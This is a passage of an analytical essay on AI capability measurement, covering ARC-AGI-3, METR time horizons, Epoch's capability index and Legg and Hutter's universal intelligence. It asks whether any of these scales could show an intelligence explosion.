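Other companies soon caught up. By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table doesn't list the harness, but it gives 99.95% for GPT-6, which matches Astra's result with the adapter, so the later scores probably come from similar settings. With scores this high, we can no longer use the test to tell which model is more capable.

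### Human parity and AGI

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the test. The action counts support him. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The foundation had expected humans to remain more efficient than AI even after AI learned to finish the games.

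The foundation nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it said at the launch that a full score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do. The foundation's position follows from Chollet's definition, under which a high score supports a claim about intelligence only within the scope the test samples, though it could look like moving the goalposts.

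The foundation's method gives a one-sided picture, however. The foundation describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and humans, and it replaces each test as AI catches up. Each new version targets tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, so the series can show where AI is behind but will never include a task at which AI is far ahead. A gap on the newest test is therefore weak evidence that AI is below human level overall.

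Parity also depends on what is measured, and Astra still cost far more per game than people did when it overtook them on moves. Its run in the standard harness cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 a game, and the adapter lowered that to about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Most people care about the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems, not about winning these games for its own sake. The foundation argues that its tests track this ability. It points out that the new reasoning models stood out on the first ARC-AGI test in late 2024, before AI coding tools became widely useful. That is some evidence for its claim, but those models were also improving on many other tests, so the result doesn't show that ARC-AGI measures anything those tests miss.

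### Chollet's case against an explosion

Chollet accepts that machines could surpass humans but rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary of a 2017 essay. Chollet writes that intelligence is situational because a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He adds that human intelligence resides mostly in our civilisation, and that the environment, not the brain, is now the bottleneck. A better brain in the same surroundings would therefore not be proportionately better at designing its successor, and the third premise of Chalmers's argument would fail.

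Chollet mocked believers in an intelligence explosion for treating intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), that this is a good description of a human from a chimpanzee's perspective. Chollet could say that much of the difference is culture, since a person who grew up alone in a forest would seem less impressive. But the brain must also matter a great deal, because chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn to read or do science.

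Chollet also used the theorem about averaging over all possible problems to argue that no intelligence is truly general. A forum post, *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that the theorem covers universes in which everything is random, while a superintelligent machine would only have to outperform humans in our universe.

The two harnesses are a small test of whether surroundings are the bottleneck. The same model scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other, so its surroundings mattered a lot, as Chollet would expect. But OpenAI removed that bottleneck by changing the software. Where AI systems can make such changes themselves, their surroundings may improve along with them. Bottlenecks such as slow experiments or a shortage of computer chips would be harder to remove.

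According to Mind Matters (2018), Chollet expects intelligence to keep growing at a linear pace, as he believes science has. Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, as with chess ratings, and Chollet would need to explain why the scale on which science has advanced linearly is the right one for intelligence.

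## METR's time horizon, which counts difficulty in human working time

ARC-AGI-3 caps its score at 100%, so it can't show how far a system has passed the human baseline. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a unit with no upper limit. It rates a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, and an AI system by the length of task it completes half the time. On this scale, the best systems went from about four minutes in 2023 to at least 16 hours in 2026.

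### From timed people to a single number

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The testers collect tasks whose results a program can check, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They pay professionals to do the tasks as quickly as possible and take the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI system then attempts every task six times.

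METR next fits a curve that predicts success from human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability that the system completes a task that takes people *t* minutes. A more able system has a higher α, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The left side is then zero, so *t* = 2^(α/β).

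If α is 4 and β is 0.8, the horizon is 2⁵ minutes, or 32 minutes. The same curve predicts that the system will complete 83% of eight-minute tasks and 17% of tasks that take about two hours. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is about ten minutes.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a system works on them. AI systems usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. A system also doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

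### Which people, and which tasks

The horizon depends on whom METR times. Most of these professionals attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they have about five years' experience on average. But they come to each task with little background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the project would finish sooner, which would give the same AI system a shorter horizon. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the sample is very small and consists of METR's own peers.

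Measuring difficulty by human time is a bigger assumption. Multiplying two 200-digit numbers by hand takes a person hours, so a pocket computer that does it instantly would have a horizon of many hours on a multiplication test. Recognising a friend's face takes a person a second, but for decades computers could hardly do it. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises METR's care with its tasks but considers the measure's premise flawed.

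The unit works only where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian say this is generally true of METR's software tasks, but they cite studies that found a weak relationship for understanding videos and for a broad range of economically useful tasks. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A 12-hour horizon therefore applies to software and closely related work.

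Human working time has no upper limit as a measure of difficulty, because a task could take someone a decade. But METR needs long tasks to measure long time horizons, and it has few of them. METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. Once a system completes most of the long tasks, there are too few failures to determine the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%.

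Even with longer tasks, the scale would also have no place for a task that a machine can do but no person could ever complete, because that task has no human completion time. The most intelligent human has no score on the scale either, because a person given a year can finish much longer tasks than one given a day. A claim about AI+ requires a human score to compare with the machine's, and a claim about AI++ also requires a score for a mouse.

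People can still use human working time to make striking claims about AI. If a machine could reliably do work that would take an expert a century, most people would call it superhuman at that work.

### From minutes to more than half a day

METR's main results show how quickly the horizon has grown.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
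| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | |

The values for the two Opus models come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes them from METR's data file. They date from after March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. METR's earlier figure for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes (5.3 hours), so the change was small compared with the differences between models.

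The uncertainty is much larger at the top of the scale. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that her forecasts for software engineering had been much too conservative, but she doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally because the test is nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

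The choice of tasks also affects the trend. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR later added tasks to its test set, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 35% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though neither model had changed. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. On the enlarged set, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

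In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones and tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

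### The same progress on two scales

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) measures AI progress without referring to how long tasks take people. It combines many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method also used in many educational tests. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty from the same results, so a model gets a high score by doing well on benchmarks where most other models do poorly. People still write the benchmarks, but the unit of measurement doesn't depend on human performance.

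Nguyen and Fithian point out that this lets Epoch combine very different benchmarks but makes the resulting number harder to interpret. Unlike an hour of work, an ECI point has no meaning outside the index. As with IQ, the scale's zero and the size of a point are conventions.

Four models have scores on both scales.

| Model | ECI | 50% horizon (minutes) | Doublings of the horizon since the previous model | Doublings per ECI point |
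|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 3.5 | | |
| o3 | 147.1 | 121 | 5.1 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 719 | 1.7 | 0.31 |

The last horizon is not strictly comparable with the others, because it includes METR's correction.

Opus 4.6 scores 24% higher than GPT-4 on the ECI, but its horizon is 205 times as long. Each ECI point corresponds to roughly a quarter to a third of a doubling in the horizon, so the index is approximately a logarithm of the horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months and each doubling adds four points, the ECI rises by 12 points a year. The ECI chart then shows a straight line and the horizon chart an exponential curve, though both describe the same models. Chalmers acknowledged this rescaling problem in theory.

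Neither scale clearly shows the true size of the gains. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated difficulty from which tasks the AI systems completed. They found that tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

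The ECI doesn't confirm this pattern. GPT-4 is near the bottom of the range where the horizon should be easiest to extend, and o3 is well above it, so we would expect the most doublings per ECI point between them, but the table shows the fewest. Perhaps software ability grew more slowly than the other abilities in the index during those two years, or perhaps ECI points are not equal steps in ability either. Four models with wide confidence intervals are not enough data to tell which.

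Forecasters nevertheless use ECI scores to predict time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon. It also describes a chart by Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, which uses Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models can do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Small differences in the conversion rate change the predictions substantially. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166, about ten points above Opus 4.6. If four points double the 50% horizon, Astra's would be about 73 hours. If three points double it, Astra's would be about 133 hours.

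In Lee's breakdown, Astra scores 170 on an index limited to mathematics and 164 on one limited to software, where Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167. Astra might therefore have a shorter horizon than Claude Fable 5.1 on METR's software tasks, despite its higher overall ECI.

### Whether a curve can show an explosion

An exponential curve is weak evidence of an intelligence explosion if the same progress is a straight line on another reasonable scale. Twelve hours of human working time is twice six, but a system with a 12-hour horizon is not necessarily twice as able as one with a six-hour horizon. By the same reasoning, a straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't rule out an explosion.

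The curve also shows how ability grows over time, whereas Chalmers's argument requires that more able systems build proportionately better successors. Horizons could double every four months because companies keep spending more, even if the systems contributed nothing to their own development.

A change in the rate of progress is harder to dismiss as a product of the scale. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, in points on Anthropic's version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) gives the confidence interval as 1.5 to 2.8. If ECI points behave like a logarithm of the time horizon, the horizon's doubling time nearly halved.

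A different scale could hide this acceleration only by compressing the range above the level Anthropic's models had reached in October 2025. On that scale, another company's progress would appear to slow down when its models reached the same level. Comparing companies that reached this level at different times would therefore help show whether the acceleration comes from the scale.

Even a real acceleration can have causes other than AI. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's publicly visible speed-up to catching up with its rivals, and he cites two economists who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. METR attributes most of it to AI. The report alarmed some forecasters. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, as saying that the explosion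 now seems set for 2027 after all. Supporting that forecast requires evidence about how much AI contributes to building AI, which neither scale measures.

### Measured output and useful output

The time horizon suits Chalmers's first reply to Dennett better than IQ does, because people care about software and METR's tasks resemble work that companies pay for. But METR chose self-contained tasks with clear instructions, and the AI systems it tested did worse on messier ones.

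Automatic scoring can check whether new code gives the right answers, but a maintainer, the person who decides what goes into a software project, also has to consider whether other people can understand the code and build on it. In follow-up work, METR found that AI systems' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result this way.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a similar shortfall. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

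Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon on this work is about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. For Google, he gets nine minutes. The horizons he would predict from the ECI are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Some of that gap comes from the choice of people METR timed. Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might finish the tasks up to ten times faster than they did. Even if that explains a full factor of ten, a three- or fourfold gap remains. So the horizon overstates how long a task one can safely hand to an AI system, but the OpenAI figures show rapid improvement on real work.

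The ECI has the same weakness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's November update found a similar weakness in judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

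Useful output can also lag even when the AI does its part well. Suppose writing code takes 35 of the 100 hours it takes to release a piece of software. If AI makes coding 3.5 times as fast, those 35 hours shrink to 10 and the release takes 75 hours, so developers can produce 33% more releases. If coding took no time, they could produce only 54% more.

With these invented figures, releases rise with coding speed but never pass a fixed limit, so coding speed would not track releases even loosely in Chalmers's sense. The limit would disappear only if AI also took over the other 65 hours of work, which include deciding what to build and checking that it works. These tasks are closer to the judgement tasks that models still do badly.

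The horizon is also only indirectly related to the speed of research. METR (2026) explains in a research note that converting one into the other requires data on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking its work. The horizon tracks something people care about, but a hundredfold rise in it does not mean a hundredfold rise in useful work.

### Whether doing more tasks makes a machine superhuman

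Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to defining "superhuman" by tasks at all, so a better test of useful output would not satisfy her. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she criticizes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's definition of superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". She thinks this definition treats a human being as a versatile machine for completing tasks and leaves out consciousness, empathy and moral understanding.

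Vallor argues that "superhuman" means "human, but more so". We don't call a cheetah superhuman for outrunning us, or a forklift for lifting more than we can. Superman counts because he also loves, grieves and doubts. If speed at a task were enough, she says, machines would have been superhuman since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke codes faster than people could.

She also criticises OpenAI for defining artificial general intelligence by economically valuable work, because this excludes everything without a market price. METR's unit is open to a related complaint. Playing with a child may take an afternoon, but that time does not measure how difficult the playing was, and a machine would deserve no praise for finishing in ten minutes.

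When Vallor put her objection to Bengio at a conference in 2023, he asked whether she thought her brain was not a machine, and why silicon couldn't perform the same computations. He was arguing about what machines could do in future, which doesn't address her point that a task score leaves out much of what people value in one another.

A more direct reply is that the work an AI does can matter greatly, even if other things matter too. Vallor seems to accept this, since she wants AI to clean up pollution, maintain infrastructure and help analyse the climate and genetics. A machine that did these things far better than people would change the world even if it felt nothing.

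Chalmers's argument depends only on this limited claim, since it is about what systems can do and doesn't rank the worth of humans and machines. Vallor's objection works against anyone who infers from a 16-hour horizon, or a 16-year one, that people have become inferior beings, but it gives no reason to doubt that the machine can do the work.

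## Universal intelligence, a measure that leaves humans out

IQ points, ARC-AGI scores and METR's hours are all based on how people perform on tasks. Chalmers's second reply to Dennett requires a measure whose content doesn't depend on humans. The best-known candidate comes from *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), published five years before Chalmers and Dennett's exchange. The paper informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then defines each part of this mathematically. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a dog or a program.

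### How the measure works

On each turn, the agent picks an action from a fixed list, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward is the agent's only guide to its goal, as food is for an animal that can't follow spoken instructions. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and it wins the coins if it is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a more capable agent notices and changes its guess.

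Any task, including its goal, then becomes a rule for producing observations and rewards. Legg and Hutter include every such rule that a computer could carry out, including rules that involve chance, as long as the total reward never exceeds 1. A game meets this condition if its prizes start at 1/2 and halve each turn, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. The complexity of an environment is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, which they call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The universal intelligence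 of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, *K*(μ) is its complexity, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in it. Σ means we add up the results for every environment.

The preference for simplicity comes from Ockham's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth number is 58. Examiners mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler, and the weights give higher scores to agents that make the same kind of choice.

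An example with three environments shows how the sum works. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, a button gives a reward only if the agent pressed the other one last time. The third is chess. The complexities in the table are far lower than those of real games, and the agents' rewards are invented.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Simple learner's reward | Chess program's reward |
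|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 1 bit | 1/2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Alternating buttons | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.65** | **0.19** |

The learner scores much higher, although it can't play chess at all. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, below a very basic learning program, because Deep Blue would miss even trivial patterns outside chess.

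Legg and Hutter also compare simple agents with one another. One environment resembles a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward each turn, while climbing earns nothing at first but lets the agent slide down for a larger reward on the next turn. Over the first two turns, resting earns about 0.05 and climbing earns 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward will usually rest, while one that looks two turns ahead will usually climb. In general, agents with longer memories or more foresight score higher, as we would expect.

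The score depends only on what an agent achieves. Legg and Hutter would call a huge table of stored answers intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments, and they give no credit for using less computing power. This fits Chalmers's stipulations that intelligence is a matter of behaviour and that speed alone doesn't add to it. Unlike an IQ, the score doesn't depend on how others perform. But like Chollet's formula, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Legg and Hutter therefore offer it as a definition, which practical tests could approximate.

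### Choosing the reference machine

Legg and Hutter claim that universal intelligence is "in no way anthropocentric". Much of this is right, because no examiner picks the tasks, the unit doesn't come from a human population, and the highest score belongs to a theoretical perfect agent instead of a person. The format probably doesn't favour humans, whose brains mostly process information from their own senses. They wonder whether a person would score much higher than some existing learning programs.

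Someone still has to choose the reference machine, and the choice affects the weights. Suppose chess enthusiasts build a computer on which a one-bit command sets up a chess game, but the game in which one button gives a reward takes three bits to describe. The weights of those two environments swap. The learner's total falls to 0.31 and the chess program's rises to 0.49, so the chess program now ranks as more intelligent, although neither system has changed.

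Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other given a translation program, so switching reference machines changes complexities by no more than the length of that program. But a 100-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and in the chess example a factor of four was enough to reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter acknowledge in the same paper that the relative intelligence of agents can change with the reference machine.

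Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how serious the problem is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* constructs reference machines that put almost all the weight on one strange environment. In a simple case, an environment with a weight of 0.999 gives the full reward forever if the agent's first action is right, and no reward otherwise. Every agent then scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001, whatever else it can do.

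Leike and Hutter use the same method against AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on a given reference machine. They choose a new machine whose dominant environment punishes AIXI's first action and rewards any other. AIXI's score can then be as close to 0 as they like, while an agent that starts differently scores close to 1. They also prove that any agent a computer could run gets nearly the maximum score on some reference machine. Even an agent that does nothing can score that high if the dominant environment gives no reward to any agent that acts.

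These results imply that a suitable reference machine could rank a mouse above Einstein, if a computer could simulate the mouse's behaviour. Chalmers rejected computational class as a measure of intelligence because it was too remote from the ordinary notion, and the same objection can be made against a measure that can rank the mouse first. So the second reply needs both universal intelligence and a good reason to choose one reference machine over another.

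Legg and Hutter respond by allowing only simple reference machines. They expect that switching between these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which do well in a wide range of environments, and they report that the ranking of their own simple agents did not depend much on the choice. Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural, since nobody builds computers on which agents succeed by doing nothing.

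This answer is plausible for some comparisons, but it is an unproven expectation. The simple agents are also an easy case, because Legg and Hutter made most of them by adding memory or foresight to the previous one. When one agent can do nearly everything another can and more, most choices of weights will rank it higher. But people and AI systems are each much better than the other at some things, so their ranking depends on the weights, as it did for the learner and the chess program.

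No one has found a neutral way to define a simple machine, either. One could require that the machine can imitate an ordinary computer with a short program, but some rigged machines pass this test. A machine that brings a chosen agent within a thousandth of the highest score may need only about ten extra bits to imitate an ordinary one. One could also require that an ordinary computer can imitate the machine with a short program, but Leike and Hutter point out that someone then has to decide which computer counts as ordinary. Another researcher tried to avoid favouring any machine by averaging over how easily they all imitate one another, but proved that no such average exists.

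Another remedy is to improve the agent. AIXI can fail because it uses the weights as its initial beliefs about the world. If it begins almost certain that any departure from a routine will end all reward forever, it never departs and so never gets the evidence that would correct this belief. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that making AIXI explore more reduces this problem. But we would still need to choose a reference machine before we could score the new agent.

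The remaining choice, of reference machine, isn't necessarily human-centred. A machine that rewards doing nothing reflects no human interest, so it is better described as arbitrary than anthropocentric. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that there is no principled way to weight goals therefore applies here more directly than Dennett's. But human interests could still affect the measure if we choose the machine that seems natural to us. Programming languages have short commands for things people often want to do, such as sorting a list or finding a date, and a reference machine based on one would give those tasks more weight.

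### Why some weights are necessary

Critics have also used the "no free lunch" theorem, which Chollet cites, against universal intelligence. The theorem assumes that every possible problem has equal weight. Under that assumption, if a sequence begins 0, 0, 0, the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0, so noticing the pattern doesn't help. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply to their measure because they don't weight problems equally.

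The reply is correct, but it shows how much the measure depends on the weights, which are the only reason an agent that notices patterns scores higher than one that doesn't. Chollet, who rejects universal intelligence as an absolute scale, would say the weights are another choice of scope.

Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can beat another in every computable environment. If a machine and a person reach the same situation and act differently, some computable environment leads to that situation and from then on gives full reward for the person's choice and none for the machine's. Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, one that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, seemed to avoid weights, but no machine can meet it across all computable environments.

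Good's comparison, which needs no weights, therefore works only on a shorter list of activities, and he took that list from what humans do. Choosing tasks without reference to humans makes it harder to state the claim that a machine is more intelligent than every person, because the claim then depends on weights that nobody has justified.

### A scale that ends at 1

The weights of all the environments add up to at most 1, as do the rewards in each environment, so universal intelligence can never exceed 1. As with a programming test marked out of 100, this cap limits how many times higher than humans an AI can score. An AI could not reach 100 times human intelligence, which Chalmers suggested as a definition of AI++, if humans already score above 0.01. Leike and Hutter mention a natural convention that gives an agent acting at random a score of one half, in which case no agent could be even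 twice as intelligent as the random one.

Chalmers's original definition could still work. It requires AI++ to exceed the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. If a mouse scores 0.55 and the most intelligent human 0.70, AI++ begins at 0.85. But if the human scores 0.80, it begins at 1.05, which no machine can reach because the scale's maximum is 1. Whether AI++ is possible would then depend on the scores of humans and mice, and nobody has been able to measure either on this scale.

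The upper limit also means that universal intelligence cannot keep amplifying itself indefinitely. If the first system scored 0.2 and each generation scored 10% higher than the last, the gains could continue for at most 16 generations, because a seventeenth would take the score past 1. Chalmers needed proportionality to hold for only a few dozen generations, but this scale may not allow even that many.

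Hutter (2012) recognised the difficulty in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a response to Chalmers's article. He agreed with most of Chalmers's analysis but thought Chalmers had avoided saying what intelligence is. He wrote that the upper limit on intelligence under his own definition would "at face value" make an explosion impossible.

Hutter illustrates this with games. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, nobody could improve on perfect play, however fast their computer. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it takes so much computation that players can only get closer to it. Suppose a chess program's intelligence, *I*, rises steadily towards a maximum of 1. Reporting 1/(1 − *I*) instead changes scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 to 10, 100 and 1,000, which turns the levelling-off into an explosion, as rescaling did with *G*.

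A measure whose tasks leave humans out can still need human judgement to decide how far apart its scores are. Hutter prefers the original scale for chess because a rise of 0.001 seems to him only a slight improvement wherever it occurs. He is judging how big an improvement feels, much as Chalmers used intuition to decide which measures to admit. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) allows the same kind of judgement by defining the singularity as exponential growth in intelligence on "an appropriate and reasonable scale".

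A tiny rise in universal intelligence could also matter a great deal. Hutter compares it to a race in which a split second decides who wins everything. Another reason is that the measure gives very little weight to problems with long descriptions. If the shortest description of a scientific problem takes 100 bits, going from complete failure to complete success on it adds less than 10⁻³⁰ to an agent's score. Many such problems together could add more, but an agent might still transform science while its total score barely rose.

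Hutter doubts that humans are close to the maximum, but can't rule it out. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and he sees no good reason why the series should end with us. This supports the claim that AI+ is possible, but doesn't settle how far beyond humans a machine could go.

He also doubts that people could recognise an intelligence explosion if one happened. If a society of programs and its whole simulated world ran a million times faster, its members would notice no change, but people outside would soon be unable to follow events. The programs might also compress their messages perfectly, which would make them look like random noise. An explosion could therefore happen without our seeing it, and we could tell it from a computer producing actual noise only by finding that the programs could do things we recognise as achievements.

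### People and programs on the same test

Since nobody can calculate universal intelligence, researchers have tried practical tests based on similar ideas. One of the earliest, the C-test, asks people to continue sequences of known complexity. For example, a, d, g, j continues with m and has a complexity of 9. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a complexity of 12 and continues with g, because it alternates between two simpler sequences. Halmes (2013) reports in *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* that people's scores on such a test were closely related to their IQs. So among people, a mathematical measure of difficulty can agree well with one derived from a human population.

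In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues gave humans and AI programs the same exercises, with an interface suited to each. The experiment, which Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe, was a first attempt at a test for any kind of subject. The programs used standard reinforcement learning, which means they learned from rewards by trial and error. They were far from generally intelligent, yet the humans did not clearly outperform them.

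Dowe and Hernández-Orallo conclude that the prototype "does not measure intelligence properly". They suggest that this is because the patterns were simple, the environments were of a limited kind, and nothing tested social behaviour. The prototype also didn't make the environments harder as a subject succeeded, although this was the original plan.

These are sensible criticisms, since a test made up of easy exercises can't separate a good learner from a much better one. But the researchers looked for faults after seeing the result because they were confident that humans are more intelligent than those programs. If we reject every universal test on which people do badly, we make humans the standard of correctness again. It would be better to fix the identified faults and then accept the result, even if people still don't win.

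The choice of reference machine is less of a problem for prediction. Leike and Hutter note that for a theoretical ideal predictor, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. A predictor sees the correct answer after each guess, whatever it guessed, so it can recover from bad initial beliefs. An agent like AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never take the action that would correct its beliefs.

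Prediction is also closely related to compression. If a predictor gives the next symbol a probability of 1/2, it can record that symbol in one bit, while a probability of 1/8 requires three. Better predictors can therefore store the same text in fewer bits. In 2007, Legg and Hutter reported that the best programs compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, while people could manage about 1, which suggests that people were still better at predicting English.

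*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found the opposite for newer models. A token is a word or part of a word, and language models learn mainly by predicting the next one. The researchers showed 60 people passages from web pages and asked them to guess each token, revealing the answer after every guess. In 18,530 guesses, people were right 29% of the time. GPT-3, a large model from 2020, was right 56% of the time on the same collection of text. A model more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3 also beat every participant.

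Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may have come from the format, because people don't naturally divide text into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much it shrank because of the format and how much because this left out rare names, which the models know better than people do.

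Models learn to give a probability to every possible token, not just to choose the most likely one. So in a second experiment, 54 people saw two candidate tokens, one from the original text and one generated by GPT-2 small, and estimated how likely each was to be the real one. From 1,640 comparisons, the researchers estimated that people were worse than GPT-2 small at giving probabilities to tokens. This result is less certain, because some participants found the scoring confusing, and people often give poor probabilities even when they know a subject well.

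### Whether prediction tracks what people care about

People wrote much more coherent text than GPT-2 did, as Shlegeris and colleagues point out, so the experiments do not show that GPT-2 was better with language in the ways people care about. A writer needs only one good way to continue a sentence and does not have to judge how likely every continuation is, as a predictor does. Knowing a vast number of facts, perhaps more than a person can remember, also helps in predicting web pages. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a system can predict text better than people and still be poor at planning.

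Prediction of this kind also depends on people, because they wrote the text. But its unit, the bit, doesn't depend on human performance, and nobody chose the task because people are good at it. Small models had already passed humans at prediction when they were still clearly worse at writing and answering questions, so a superhuman score doesn't establish that a system is superhuman at anything people value. The score also can't show an intelligence explosion by itself, since no predictor can need fewer than zero bits.

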